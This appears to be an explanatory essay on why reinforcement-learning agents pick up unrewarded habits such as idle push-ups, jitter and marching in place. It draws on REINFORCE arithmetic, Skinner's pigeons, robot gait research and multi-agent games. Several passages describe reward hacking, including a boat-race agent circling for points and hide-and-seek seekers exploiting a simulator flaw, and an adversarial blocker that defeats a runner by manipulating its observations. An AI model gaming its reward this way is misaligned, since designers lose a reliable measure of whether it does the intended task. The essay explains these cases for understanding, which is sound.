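# Why reinforcement-learning agents develop behaviour that nobody rewarded

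## What does it mean to train an agent by reward, and what is puzzling about idle push-ups?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to act by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number, and a training procedure uses that number to change how the program acts next time. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play Atari games and Go and to steer simulated bodies over obstacle courses, and AI companies now apply it to language models. The trained programs often behave in ways that the scoring rule doesn't cover. Some of this behaviour obviously serves the task, but some looks as pointless as a robot doing push-ups while it waits for work.

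### Agents, episodes and rewards

The agent is the program that acts, and its environment is everything it acts on. For a simulated robot, the environment is a physics simulator that advances in short steps. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation and picks an action, and the simulator computes what happens next. An episode is one run from start to finish. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) used a simulated humanoid with episodes of ten seconds, or 200 steps. At every step the agent received 49 numbers describing the state of its body and output 20 numbers that set the positions of its head, elbows, hips, knees and other joints. The episode ended early if the robot was about to fall over.

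The agent picks its actions by a rule called its policy. Here the policy is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The network gives the probability of each action in each situation, so an agent in the same situation may act differently from one episode to the next. Without that variation, the training procedure would have nothing to compare.

The reward is the number that the training process assigns to what the agent did. It can arrive at every step, and the rewards of an episode add up to the return. Many training procedures discount rewards that lie further off, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma), slightly below 1, for every step of delay:

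R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 200 counts for only about 0.135 at step 1. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) states the aim of training as finding the parameters that maximise the expected discounted return. If the designer cares about elegance, safety or common sense, the rewards have to reflect them somehow, because training aims at nothing else.

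Designers can reward an agent at every step or only for the final result of a task. The simulated humanoid that Heess and colleagues trained to run over obstacles earned reward at every step, mostly in proportion to its forward speed, with a bonus for not having fallen, a penalty for straying from the middle of the track and a small penalty for the torque in its joints. With an outcome reward, which comes only for the final result, the designer doesn't have to guess which intermediate steps are good, but the agent gets very little to learn from. Designers therefore often make the task easier to learn by adding shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate steps. As a baseline for a robot arm learning to lift a red cube, Groth and colleagues used an agent with hand-designed extra rewards for reaching the cube and for moving it.

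### How the training loop works

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay mostly about language models, describes training by reward as sampling some episodes, computing their reward, and changing the policy so that it does more of what scored high and less of what scored low. The essay calls this one-sentence account a gross simplification. In more detail, the loop has four steps.

1. The agent runs through many episodes with its current policy, and the computer records every situation, action and reward.
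2. For each recorded action, the computer adds up the rewards that came after it and subtracts a baseline, the average reward one would have expected anyway. The result is positive if things went better than usual and negative if they went worse.
3. The training procedure changes the parameters slightly, so that actions with a positive result become more probable in the situations where they occurred, and actions with a negative result less probable.
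4. The agent starts again with the changed policy.

Each round of training changes the policy only a little. In their benchmark test with a humanoid, Heess and colleagues collected 128,000 time steps for each round of updates, and their algorithm penalised any update that moved the policy too far from its previous version.

There is a compact formula for steps 2 and 3, and it repays a close look. For one episode, the change to the parameters is proportional to

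Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (Rₜ − bₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s at step t. Nudging the parameters in the direction ∇ log π makes that action more probable. Rₜ is the return from step t onwards, and bₜ is the baseline. The Σ adds up the nudges from every step of the episode.

So an outcome reward at the end of an episode adjusts every action in it. The formula accounts for whether an action came before the reward, but not whether it contributed to the result. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on how to interpret reward, similarly describes reward as "the reinforcer of those things which came before it".

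Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. The formula does not solve it within a single episode, but averaging over many episodes does, as far as anything can. A clumsy grip turns up more often in failed episodes than in successful ones, so over thousands of episodes the nudges against it outweigh the nudges in its favour.

Heess and colleagues reduced this problem by cutting episodes into shorter windows and using a learned estimate of future return in place of the rewards beyond each window. If that estimate were perfect, an action that didn't change the agent's prospects would receive no credit on average. But the estimate is learned from the same noisy episodes, and as long as it is wrong, idle actions still get some credit or blame.

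Training can only strengthen what the agent already does now and then, so any behaviour in a finished agent, useful or useless, had to occur at some point before a reward could affect it. Heess and colleagues point out that their walker had to clear some obstacles by chance before it could learn to clear them reliably, and that such lucky successes would be extremely rare on a course with only very tall hurdles.

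### An agent that waits and then lifts a box

In a simple example, a simulated humanoid has to lift a box. Each episode has 200 steps. For the first 160, the box is locked to the floor, and the agent either does push-ups or stands still while it waits. Then the lock opens and the agent tries to lift the box. It gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. There are no other rewards or penalties, and there is no discounting, to keep the arithmetic simple. An agent that stands still through the wait lifts the box in 80% of episodes.

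Now suppose that in one episode the agent happens to do push-ups for 160 steps and then lifts the box in 40. The return is 1 and the baseline is 0.8, so all 200 actions receive a weight of +0.2, and training makes each of them a little more probable. If the lift had failed, all 200 would have received a weight of −0.8, and training would have made the push-ups less probable along with the attempted lift.

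After long training, the agent does push-ups until the lock opens, then gets up and lifts the box. The designers rewarded it only for lifting boxes, so why does it do push-ups?

Most of what a trained agent does, such as bending its knees, is behaviour that nobody rewarded separately, and that is much of the method's appeal. The two-legged walker of Heess and colleagues learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, although its reward had no term for jumping or crouching. A walker that jumps the hurdles in its way gets further than one that does not, which is enough to explain the jumping. So the lack of a reward term for push-ups does not by itself make them puzzling.

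Push-ups are harder to explain because they have no such apparent link to the box. But a reward that measures only results doesn't specify how to achieve them, and agents can do so in odd ways. *PEBBLE* (2021), which presents a method for training agents with human feedback, describes a simulated walker that reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. Training a walker to use both legs took 200 questions to a human judge. Heess and colleagues found that their humanoids moved in markedly different ways depending on the random numbers with which training began. Some of these differences went along with better or worse performance, but others did not, which suggests that the agents had found different but equally good solutions, and that chance determined which one each agent learned.

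These cases concern how an agent does its task, though. An agent that walks on one leg is still walking, whereas the push-ups happen when the agent has no task to do.

### Did this ever happen?

The push-ups are an illustration. There appears to be no documented case of an agent that was rewarded only for a task and began doing push-ups while it waited. There are a few similar cases, but in each of them someone or something called for the exercise.

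Two real robots are known for their push-ups. Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas does them on video because its developers wanted a demonstration, according to heise online's *Human-like movement*. The engineers had replaced its hands with rubber stumps so that it would not slip. The Japanese robot Kengoro can do push-ups and sit-ups too, which Science News' *Boy robot passes agility tests* (2017) attributes to a body modelled closely on human anatomy. Neither report describes push-ups as a habit that developed during training.

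The simulated humanoid of Groth and colleagues comes closer. It had no task, only a curiosity reward: a second network tried to predict what would happen next, and the agent earned more reward the more wrong the prediction was. After roughly 40,000 episodes it learned to catch itself when falling backwards, then to sit down, and then it went through what the researchers call "ground exercises" before returning to walking at around 55,000 episodes. On film this might well pass for a robot working out to kill time, but the agent was being rewarded for unfamiliar movements. As the predictions improved, the reward shifted to other movements.

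In a more recent case, researchers at MIT left 13 agents, each running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for 30 hours without assignments. The agents made up challenges for themselves, such as throwing a ring or climbing a spire. But the case is a poor parallel to the idle push-ups because the agents' standing instructions described them as "naturally curious", according to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, a second-hand news report.

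It is also doubtful that neat push-ups would emerge from scratch. DeepMind (2017) noted that its simulated bodies often did not move like humans when they learned without human examples. An agent with idle time and 20 joints would more plausibly rock, twitch or paddle with its arms. "Push-ups" is best read as shorthand for any repeated movement that has no evident use and that a human viewer would recognise as an activity. Trained agents do show behaviour of this broader kind (many game-playing agents jitter, for instance), even if the push-ups are invented.

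### Four explanations for the same video

There are four candidate explanations for the push-ups:

- They make no difference to the expected reward (reward-neutral behaviour), and they drifted in by chance or grew more frequent because they happened to come before successful lifts that they did not cause (superstitious behaviour).
- They help the agent lift the box by a route that nobody noticed, perhaps because the agent gets up from the floor into a better stance (instrumental behaviour).
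- The reward pays for them through a flaw in its design (reward hacking, also called specification gaming), much as the boat-race agent in OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* scored by circling a lagoon and hitting targets instead of finishing the course.
- They are a habit from other situations, in which the movement once earned something, and the policy carries it over into the wait.

The explanations can overlap. For example, an agent may pick up a movement by chance that later turns out to be useful. Whether a solution is clever or exploits a flaw also depends on what the designer wanted, which is not recorded in the agent. DeepMind (2020) places unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with AlphaGo's Move 37 as an example of a welcome one, and acknowledges that there is no objective way to separate the clever ones from the exploits.

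A recording of the agent can't show which of the four cases applies, because it would look the same in all of them. The developer of one game-playing agent, writing in a forum thread as DIAMBRA_AIArena, described how the agent paced back and forth although no reward called for it, which a viewer could take for a tic. When asked what would happen if the character stood still, the developer answered that the opponent chases it and kills it. This suggests that the pacing is useful, but the comparison was with a script that never does anything, so it shows that total inaction is fatal and leaves open whether pacing in particular is needed. Even so, the developer learned more by changing the agent's behaviour than anyone could have by watching the original run.

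Each explanation leads to a different prediction. Suppose the designers add a small penalty for effort, like the torque penalty that Heess and colleagues used. If the push-ups make no difference to the lift, they now only reduce the agent's reward, so further training should remove them. If they raise the success rate from 80% to 85%, they are worth 0.05 per episode and should survive any penalty smaller than that. If a faulty sensor causes push-ups to be rewarded, more training may well produce more of them, possibly at the expense of lifting boxes, until somebody repairs the sensor or the penalty exceeds the reward. If the push-ups are a habit from elsewhere, the penalty works only in situations where the agent trains with it. The same agent may do push-ups again if it is made to wait in front of a door, with no further training.

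## How can a behaviour that earns nothing survive training?

Training by reward reliably changes a behaviour only if the behaviour raises or lowers the reward. If push-ups have no effect on the lift, training does not reliably stop an agent that already does them. Chance alone can also lead an agent that starts with no preference between push-ups and standing still to do push-ups in nearly every episode, as a short calculation shows.

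### The arithmetic of a useless choice

Suppose, to keep things simple, that the agent makes only one choice while it waits: it either does push-ups until the lock opens or stands still. Call the probability of push-ups p. A network doesn't usually output a probability directly. It outputs a number z that can take any value, and the program converts z into a probability. For a choice between two actions, z is the log-odds:

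z = log(p / (1 − p))

At z = 0 the agent does push-ups half the time, at z = 2 about 88% of the time, and at z = −2 about 12% of the time.

The simplest version of the training rule from the previous section is called REINFORCE. It has a learning rate α, which sets the size of the steps, and at first it can do without a baseline. After an episode with reward R, it changes z as follows:

- after push-ups, z rises by αR(1 − p)
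- after standing still, z falls by αRp

Either way, a success makes the agent's choice more probable next time, and a failure, with R = 0, changes nothing. Since the push-ups don't affect the lift, the average reward r is 0.8 with or without them. The agent does push-ups with probability p, so the expected change is

E[Δz] = p · αr(1 − p) − (1 − p) · αrp = 0

The two terms cancel for any value of p. If the agent does push-ups in 90% of episodes, nine successes follow push-ups for every one that follows standing still. But each of the nine raises z by only 0.1α, while the one after standing still lowers it by 0.9α.

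But the change is zero only on average. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.5, a successful lift after push-ups raises p to about 0.512, and a successful lift after standing still lowers it to about 0.488. The next episode starts from the new value, and nothing pulls p back. So z wanders like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

Subtracting a baseline of 0.8 makes the steps smaller. A success now counts as +0.2 and a failure as −0.8, and the expected change is still zero. The variance of a single change, with b for the baseline, is

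Var(Δz) = α² · E[(R − b)²] · p(1 − p)

Without a baseline, the middle factor is 0.80. With the baseline, it is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, a fifth as much. The remaining variance comes from lifts that succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the push-ups. If the agent lifted the box every time, the reward would always equal the baseline, so the drift would stop and the agent would keep whatever habit it had by then.

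The remaining noise is enough to create a habit. With α = 0.1, a typical step in z is 0.02 when p is 0.5. The typical distance covered by random steps grows with the square root of their number, so after 10,000 episodes z will typically have moved by nearly 2. One training run could easily end with an agent that does push-ups in more than 80% of episodes, and another, identical except for its random numbers, with an agent that hardly does any. Designers can also exaggerate a slight preference without meaning to. If they set the finished agent to take its most probable action every time, an agent with a p of 0.55 will do push-ups in every episode.

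### Why a useless habit is hard to unlearn

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0099 when p = 0.99. Random steps in z are therefore about five times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5. A given step in z also changes p much less when p is near 0 or 1, so p moves about 127 times less per episode at 0.99 than at 0.5. Once chance has brought the agent to 99% push-ups, it will probably stay near there for a long time. With enough training z could wander back, but training may end first.

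Now let each wait with push-ups cost the agent a small amount c. The expected change is no longer zero:

E[Δz] = −αcp(1 − p)

This pulls p down from any starting value, but the pull contains the same factor p(1 − p), so it is about 25 times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. With α = 0.1 and c = 0.01, and ignoring the random steps, an undecided agent takes about 4,900 episodes to go from 50% push-ups to 25%. An agent with an entrenched habit takes about 108,000 episodes to go from 99% to 50%, including about 95,000 to go from 99% to 90%.

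So a small penalty does eventually remove useless push-ups, but it can be a misleading test of whether they are useless. Designers who add the penalty and check after 10,000 episodes will find push-ups in 98.9% of them, and could easily conclude that the push-ups are useful. Comparing the agent's success rate with and without push-ups would help, because that comparison doesn't depend on how fast the agent learns.

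In the calculation, a separate parameter controls the push-ups. In a real network, the same parameters affect behaviour in many situations, so an update that improves the lift may also change the push-ups. This can remove a useless habit much faster than the formula predicts, or introduce one that drift alone would never have produced.

### Long waits, random actions and free movement

Three common features of training make useless behaviour more likely. One is long episodes. In the full example, the agent chooses an action at each of the 160 steps of the wait, and all 160 choices share the credit or blame for one lift. If the same z governs an independent choice at every step, the variance of the change per episode is 160 times that of a single choice, and the typical change is nearly 13 times larger. The expected change is still zero, so a longer wait adds noise without adding information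 about push-ups.

Learned estimates of future return, like those Heess and colleagues used, would remove this noise if they were accurate. But they are inaccurate early in training, and a habit produced by those errors can persist after the errors are gone.

Many designers also pay the agent for acting at random. Entropy is a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions: it is zero if the agent always does the same thing and highest if all actions are equally likely. An entropy bonus adds a small multiple β of this quantity to the reward, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives and doesn't settle too early on a bad one. For the choice between push-ups and standing still, the bonus changes z on average by

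−αβz · p(1 − p)

This pulls z towards 0, where the agent does push-ups half the time. The bonus works against an entrenched habit, but it also prevents the agent from giving up push-ups altogether. If doing push-ups reduces the reward by c, the opposing pulls balance at z = −c/β. With c and β both at 0.01, the agent still does push-ups in 27% of episodes, however long it trains.

When an agent has many possible actions, the effect looks more like fidgeting than a habit. Suppose a game offers 15 actions, one of which is to do nothing. While no action matters, the bonus favours a policy in which the agent does something in 14 steps out of 15.

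Movement also usually has no downside in a simulator. An animal that thrashes about while it waits for food burns energy that it has to replace, and it may hurt itself. A simulated agent doesn't run out of energy, and it can't be injured unless the designers include injuries. Its network does the same amount of computation to output "do nothing" as to output any other action. A reward that covers only the lift doesn't favour rest over movement, although people tend to see rest as the natural state and movement as something that needs a reason.

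Designers can penalise movement, within limits. In *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, a 2025 study of simulated computer users, too large a penalty for effort stopped the simulated user from moving at all. Similarly, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), extra searches occasionally help a language model that looks things up and rarely hurt it, so the number of searches gradually rises unless the reward penalises them.

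### Skinner's pigeons

The idea that lucky successes can entrench a useless act is older than reinforcement learning on computers. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner described an experiment with eight pigeons whose weight he had reduced to 75% of normal. Each bird spent a few minutes a day in a cage. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, regardless of what the bird was doing.

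Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned anticlockwise about the cage two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these movements had been prominent before the feedings began.

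According to Skinner, each bird happened to be doing something when the food appeared and therefore tended to do it again, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next feeding. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop, and Steele (2019) notes that it is usually called adventitious reinforcement.

The habits were arbitrary but lasting. One bird, fed once a minute, began with a sharp movement of the head to the left, which grew over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left. After Skinner stopped the feedings, the bird made more than 10,000 hops before it more or less stopped. It started hopping again when the feedings resumed. Skinner then let the habit die out a second time and restarted the feedings, but the bird began walking around the cage instead and never returned to hopping.

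This resembles the agent with its push-ups, but the mechanism differs. Under REINFORCE there is no positive feedback on average, because the more often the agent does push-ups, the less each success adds to z. Also, the food in Skinner's cage always came, so for an agent with an accurate baseline, the difference between reward and baseline would be zero and it would learn no habit. The box-lifting agent can pick up push-ups only because its lifts sometimes fail.

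Skinner's explanation is also doubtful for pigeons. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the study with more careful records of what each bird did and when. Four of their six pigeons received food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds. After enough sessions, the behaviour between feedings fell into two groups. Soon after food, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or moved along the wall, and these "interim activities" differed from bird to bird. Later in the interval they switched to a "terminal response", which continued until the food came. With one partial exception, this was pecking at the wall that held the food opening.

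Accidental reward doesn't easily explain how the pecking developed. During the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their head in the food opening. They were also doing this most often when food arrived, so on Skinner's account the behaviour should have grown stronger. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, without having pecked in any earlier one. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that regular feeding brings out behaviour typical of the species, since pigeons peck at food. They conceded that this doesn't explain every case. The exceptional bird, for example, kept its head in the opening as its terminal response until the researchers changed the feeding schedule.

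Skinner wasn't persuaded. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* page quotes him as saying that he is quite sure of his original observation and has repeated it many times, often in front of an audience. But both experiments found birds with fixed and useless routines, so the disagreement is mostly about the cause. In *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe trained six pigeons to report, by pecking one of two keys, whether their own peck had caused an event. The birds were most accurate when the event was a light going out and least accurate when it was food, but they weren't generally biased towards reporting that they had caused it. A superstitious animal may therefore be able to tell, at least partly, that its ritual has no effect.

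The pigeons' interim activities are the closest parallel to push-ups during a wait. They rarely occurred right before food, so accidental reward is a poor explanation for them. It is a better explanation for the box-lifting agent's push-ups, because without discounting, the training rule gives a push-up at step 1 as much credit as the final heave at step 200. But a newly initialised network has no ready-made behaviour like the pigeon's pecking unless its designers supply it, for instance through recordings of human movement or earlier training on other tasks.

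### Superstition that feeds on itself

Some learning methods do produce the feedback loop that Skinner had in mind. Suppose the agent keeps a running average of the reward after each choice, instead of adjusting probabilities, and always picks the choice with the higher average. It tries standing still once and fails to lift the box, then tries push-ups once and succeeds. The average is now 0 for standing still and 1 for push-ups, so it does push-ups again. Over time the average for push-ups falls to the true value of 0.8, but the average for standing still stays at 0 because the agent never stands still again.

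The chance of this start is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. In those runs, the agent does push-ups forever because of one unlucky lift. In another 16% of runs, it has the opposite luck and never does push-ups again. More data doesn't help, because all of it is about the choice the agent already prefers.

Designers can fix this by making the agent try the other choice now and then. Even one random choice in 20 would eventually correct the average for standing still. Random actions keep some of the fidgeting going, but they also protect against superstition, so designers can't simply do without them.

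### Is jitter a sign of a poor agent?

Jitter is the most common form of apparently useless movement in trained agents. Many game-playing agents press left, then right, then left again, undoing each move with the next. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, an early agent twitched the paddle back and forth while the ball was far away. This looks stupid to a human viewer, but people disagree about whether it is.

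The argument for treating the jitter as harmless is that the agent loses no reward by moving. If the ball is far away, it makes no difference where the paddle goes for the next few frames, provided that it gets back in time. People see the twitching as a symptom because a healthy animal doesn't waste its strength like that. If the argument is right, jitter should fade where movement is penalised or where a wrong move would lose the game. Viewers do report that the Breakout paddle moves more smoothly when the ball is close, although this is an impression from videos rather than a measurement.

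The argument that jitter is a flaw starts from how the agent chooses actions. An agent of this type estimates the value of each action and takes the highest. If it switches from left to right and back within a few frames, the ranking of its estimates must be changing, although the situation on the screen has hardly changed. Estimates that change with a few irrelevant pixels may also be wrong when the choice of action matters. Jitter can slow down learning too, because each pointless action is one more that could be wrongly credited for a reward. And stronger agents often seem to move more like people, which would be surprising if jitter were harmless.

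Each side is right about a different situation. If left and right are really worth the same, an error of about 0.01 in the estimates is enough to reverse their order from frame to frame, without reducing the agent's reward. If left is worth 0.8 and right 0.6, the same error will hardly ever change the choice. Jitter far from the ball therefore shows that the estimates are noisy, but not that the noise does any damage. Jitter at the moment of the hit would be much more worrying, so a viewer judging the agent should pay more attention to when it jitters than to how much.

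Jitter can cause problems on real machines even if it doesn't affect the reward. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares two policies for keeping a walking exoskeleton upright when something pushes it. Without a penalty for abrupt changes, the policy produced noisy positions and made the knee motor flip between extreme torques. The penalty eliminated the harmful vibrations and also helped the exoskeleton recover its balance more efficiently, with shorter movements.

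### Robots that march on the spot

The best-documented examples of unneeded movement during a wait come from legged robots. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) note that many walking policies learned in simulation cannot stand still and "instead walk in place". A typical reward measures how well the robot matches a commanded speed, and when that speed is zero, a robot that marches on the spot matches it about as well as one that stands.

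When the researchers rewarded the humanoid robot Digit only for moving at the right speed and orientation, it learned to get about by hopping with both feet. This satisfied the commands, because the reward didn't specify a gait, but it wasn't what the researchers wanted. They therefore added a reward for having just one foot on the ground while walking.

For standing, they didn't reward having both feet on the ground, because that would have penalised the step a robot needs to take when somebody shoves it. They relied instead on the other reward terms, most of which are higher when the robot stands still than when it steps in place, so fidgeting now lowered its reward. These terms included small rewards for low torque and for changing little from one action to the next, and another for holding the arms near a set position, to prevent unwanted arm movements.

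van Marum and colleagues leave open why such extra terms are necessary. The basic reward may really be indifferent to the unwanted movements, or it may favour better movement that the training procedure fails to find. Only the first would be reward-neutral behaviour in the strict sense. The second would be a mistake that costs the agent something, and more training or a better algorithm might correct it.

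Other designers also address standing separately. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) adds a training stage for it, with heavier penalties on motor speed and on changes of action. *AURA* (2025) penalises leaving the rest pose only when the command is to stand still, and *STEP* (2026), which concerns walking humanoids, has a similar penalty. *FORGE* (2026) rewards keeping both feet down and penalises motion, both only when the commanded speed is close to zero. These additions suggest that designers don't expect a robot to stand still just because its commanded speed is zero. They don't prove that the robots would otherwise fidget, since designers may include them as a precaution.

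Some unwanted movement in robots, however, has more to do with what they practised than with random drift. *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running* (2025) reports that the two-legged robot Cassie tended to creep forward at a commanded speed of zero, and attributes this to training that consisted mostly of running and accelerating. The researchers got Cassie to step in place by commanding a slightly negative speed. In *No More Marching*, Dugar, Gadde and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in robots that have to reach a spot close by. Policies trained to match a speed march there inefficiently, and a reward for reaching the target position and direction produced more natural movement.

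Idling can also survive training without earning anything. *Dejavu* (2025) describes a robot policy that learns from records of earlier attempts and is penalized for idling. Without that penalty, the policy succeeded about as often but took noticeably longer. If only success is rewarded, neither idling nor unnecessary movement lowers the reward. But this robot was also rewarded for resembling a successful earlier attempt, and a robot that hardly moves can keep resembling it, so the idling may have earned something.

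A useful movement is just as easy to mistake for a useless one. In a ten-second walk, the policies of van Marum and colleagues used at least 33 joules per metre more than the manufacturer's controller for the robot Digit, and they made the robot stomp audibly. The researchers had pushed the simulated robot at random moments throughout training, and they suspect that the heavy steps keep it ready for the next push, although they at first count the extra energy as wasted.

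## When does an odd behaviour help the agent do its task?

If heavy steps do keep a Digit robot ready for the next push, they are instrumental behaviour, meaning that nobody rewards them but they make later reward more likely. Jumping over a hurdle is also instrumental, but it doesn't look odd because anyone can see what it achieves. Instrumental behaviour looks odd only when the viewer can't see how it helps. An outcome reward strengthens whatever raises the chance of success, whether or not the designers see the connection.

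### An advantage too small to see

Suppose that push-ups now help a little. The agent lifts the box in 82% of episodes after push-ups and in 80% after standing still. Designers who want to detect this by counting successes need a lot of episodes, because luck affects both rates. With n episodes of each kind, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error due to luck) is

SE = √((0.82 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.20) / n) = √(0.3076 / n)

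A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors. For a true difference of 0.02, that requires about 3,100 episodes of each kind, and even then the measured difference will fall below the threshold about half the time. With only 100 episodes of each kind, the standard error is 0.055, and the push-ups will look harmful about a third of the time.

Watching 6,200 ten-second episodes takes about 17 hours. The agent seems to exercise for no reason to someone who watches for only an afternoon.

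The training rule makes the same comparison automatically. Under REINFORCE, the two terms that cancelled when push-ups were useless no longer cancel:

E[Δz] = α · (0.82 − 0.80) · p(1 − p)

With α = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this is a pull of 0.0005 per episode, 40 times smaller than the typical random step of 0.02. But the total pull grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while the typical sum of the random steps grows only with the square root of that number. If p stayed near 0.5, the total pull would be twice as large as that sum after 6,400 episodes. This is nearly the same number as before because an episode provides no more information in training than it does to a person keeping a tally, although training runs through far more episodes.

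If we ignore the random steps, the agent goes from 50% push-ups to 90% in about 6,600 episodes. An agent that starts at 1% first needs about 54,000 episodes to reach 50%. The random steps can still move a training run in the wrong direction. An agent at 50% has less than a 1% chance of ever falling to 12% push-ups with the baseline, but more than a one-in-three chance without it.

These numbers are small for a large training run. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), a study of simulated hide-and-seek, reports a run of 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours. At that rate, 6,200 episodes take about six seconds. An advantage of only 0.2 percentage points would require about 640,000 episodes, or ten minutes.

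### What could push-ups do for a lift?

Push-ups don't make an agent stronger in an ordinary simulator, because the designers set the limits of its motors in advance and exercise doesn't change them. For example, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated wrestlers and limited their motor commands to a fixed range. Unless somebody has programmed muscles that grow or warm up, push-ups have to help in some other way.

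Push-ups might help by giving the agent a better starting posture, but that would explain only the last one before the lock opens. An agent coming out of a push-up already has its hands near the floor, where the box is, while a standing agent has to bend down without toppling over. Agents do find unusual movements that work. In DeepMind's *OP3 Soccer Team*, small humanoid robots turn by pivoting on the corner of one foot, covering 180 degrees in two or three steps. But an agent that knows when the lock will open could stand still until shortly before and then do a single push-up.

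Push-ups might also help the agent keep time. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a task that consists largely of waiting. The agent looks at a screen and can move its gaze. A red signal flashes, and a yellow one follows 0.17 to 1.67 seconds later. The agent then has to wait for the same length of time before looking at a target. It gets a reward if the wait is about right, and nothing for what it does in the meantime.

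Some of the agents had a network with memory. Between the two flashes, they kept their gaze almost still while an internal signal rose. During the wait, the signal fell and their gaze moved steadily to the target. Other agents had no memory, so their network could respond only to the current picture. Deverett and colleagues were somewhat surprised that these agents learned the task at all, though more slowly and less accurately. After the red flash, their gaze moved along a fixed path, and at the yellow flash it turned onto another fixed path that ended at the target. The gaze travelled further when the first interval was longer, so its position on the screen recorded how much time had passed.

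The agent seems to use these eye movements to keep time, since the agents with an internal clock in their network hardly moved their gaze while they measured the first interval. A viewer who knew nothing about the network could easily mistake the movements for fidgeting. According to Deverett and colleagues, rats trained to wait for a set time have also developed fixed routines that fill the interval.

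An agent that has no memory and can't see the lock could time its lift in the same way, but not with perfect push-ups. Each push-up would return the body to the same position, so the network couldn't distinguish the tenth from the first. The agent would have to change something with each push-up, for instance by creeping forward a little.

### Hiders, wrestlers and a body on the floor

Baker and colleagues gave no reward for using objects in the hide-and-seek game. One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around an arena with walls, boxes and two ramps, and they can drag objects or lock them in place. The hiders get 1 if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose 10 if they stray too far outside the arena. For the first 96 of the 240 steps, the seekers can't move and no agent gets any reward.

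This preparation phase resembles the wait before the box unlocks. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders used this phase to push boxes together and lock them into a shelter. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to get in over a ramp. The hiders then began dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building anything, which might look like a pointless compulsion to someone who had never seen a seeker use a ramp.

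After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers were climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. The researchers had expected the previous strategy to be the last. Riding the box works because the simulator lets agents propel themselves even when they aren't touching the ground. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes as well.

The hiders began to lock the ramps only after the seekers had started to use them, which is good evidence that locking the ramps was instrumental. The reward is a worse guide, because a useful behaviour can appear while the reward goes down if the opponents are improving too. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time.

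Bansal and colleagues' wrestlers also learned from winning and losing. At first they got extra reward for standing up and staying near the centre of the ring, but the researchers phased this out over the first 10–15% of training. The simulated humanoids learned to knock each other over with their heads, and in one run an agent at the edge of the ring stepped aside as its opponent charged. In a penalty shoot-out, the kicker darted left and right when it got close to the ball. The researchers interpret this movement as a feint, though it looks much like the jitter of the Breakout paddle.

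That interpretation comes from watching the agents, whereas the experiment by Bansal and colleagues tested the reward. When they kept the extra reward throughout training, the wrestlers only stood and moved to the centre, and they lost to wrestlers trained mostly on winning. So the fighting moves came from competition. The wrestlers also stayed up longer than an agent trained to walk in a simulated wind that they had never encountered, averaging 372 steps against 179 in the weakest wind. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a short account of the same work, says that the walkers fell over immediately, which overstates the difference.

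The most convincing case is a behaviour that looks like total failure. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents against the finished agents of Bansal and colleagues. In one game, a runner has to reach a line and a blocker has to stop it. The new blocker never stood up. It fell to the floor and lay there contorted, and it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

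A limp opponent and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of games against the runner, so unfamiliar behaviour alone didn't explain its losses. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, it won 99% of the time. The blocker's contortions therefore worked through what the runner observed. They caused its network to output bad actions, and the runner fell over without the blocker having to touch it.

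The evidence is thinner for the game character that paced back and forth. The example came from DIAMBRA_AIArena, whose platform for training agents on old fighting games is described in *DIAMBRA Arena* (2022). The opponent was a script built into the game, and the agent's moves caused it to let the time run out. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asked whether the pacing was needed to keep the script from attacking. The developer's reply ruled out standing still, but no other alternative to pacing.

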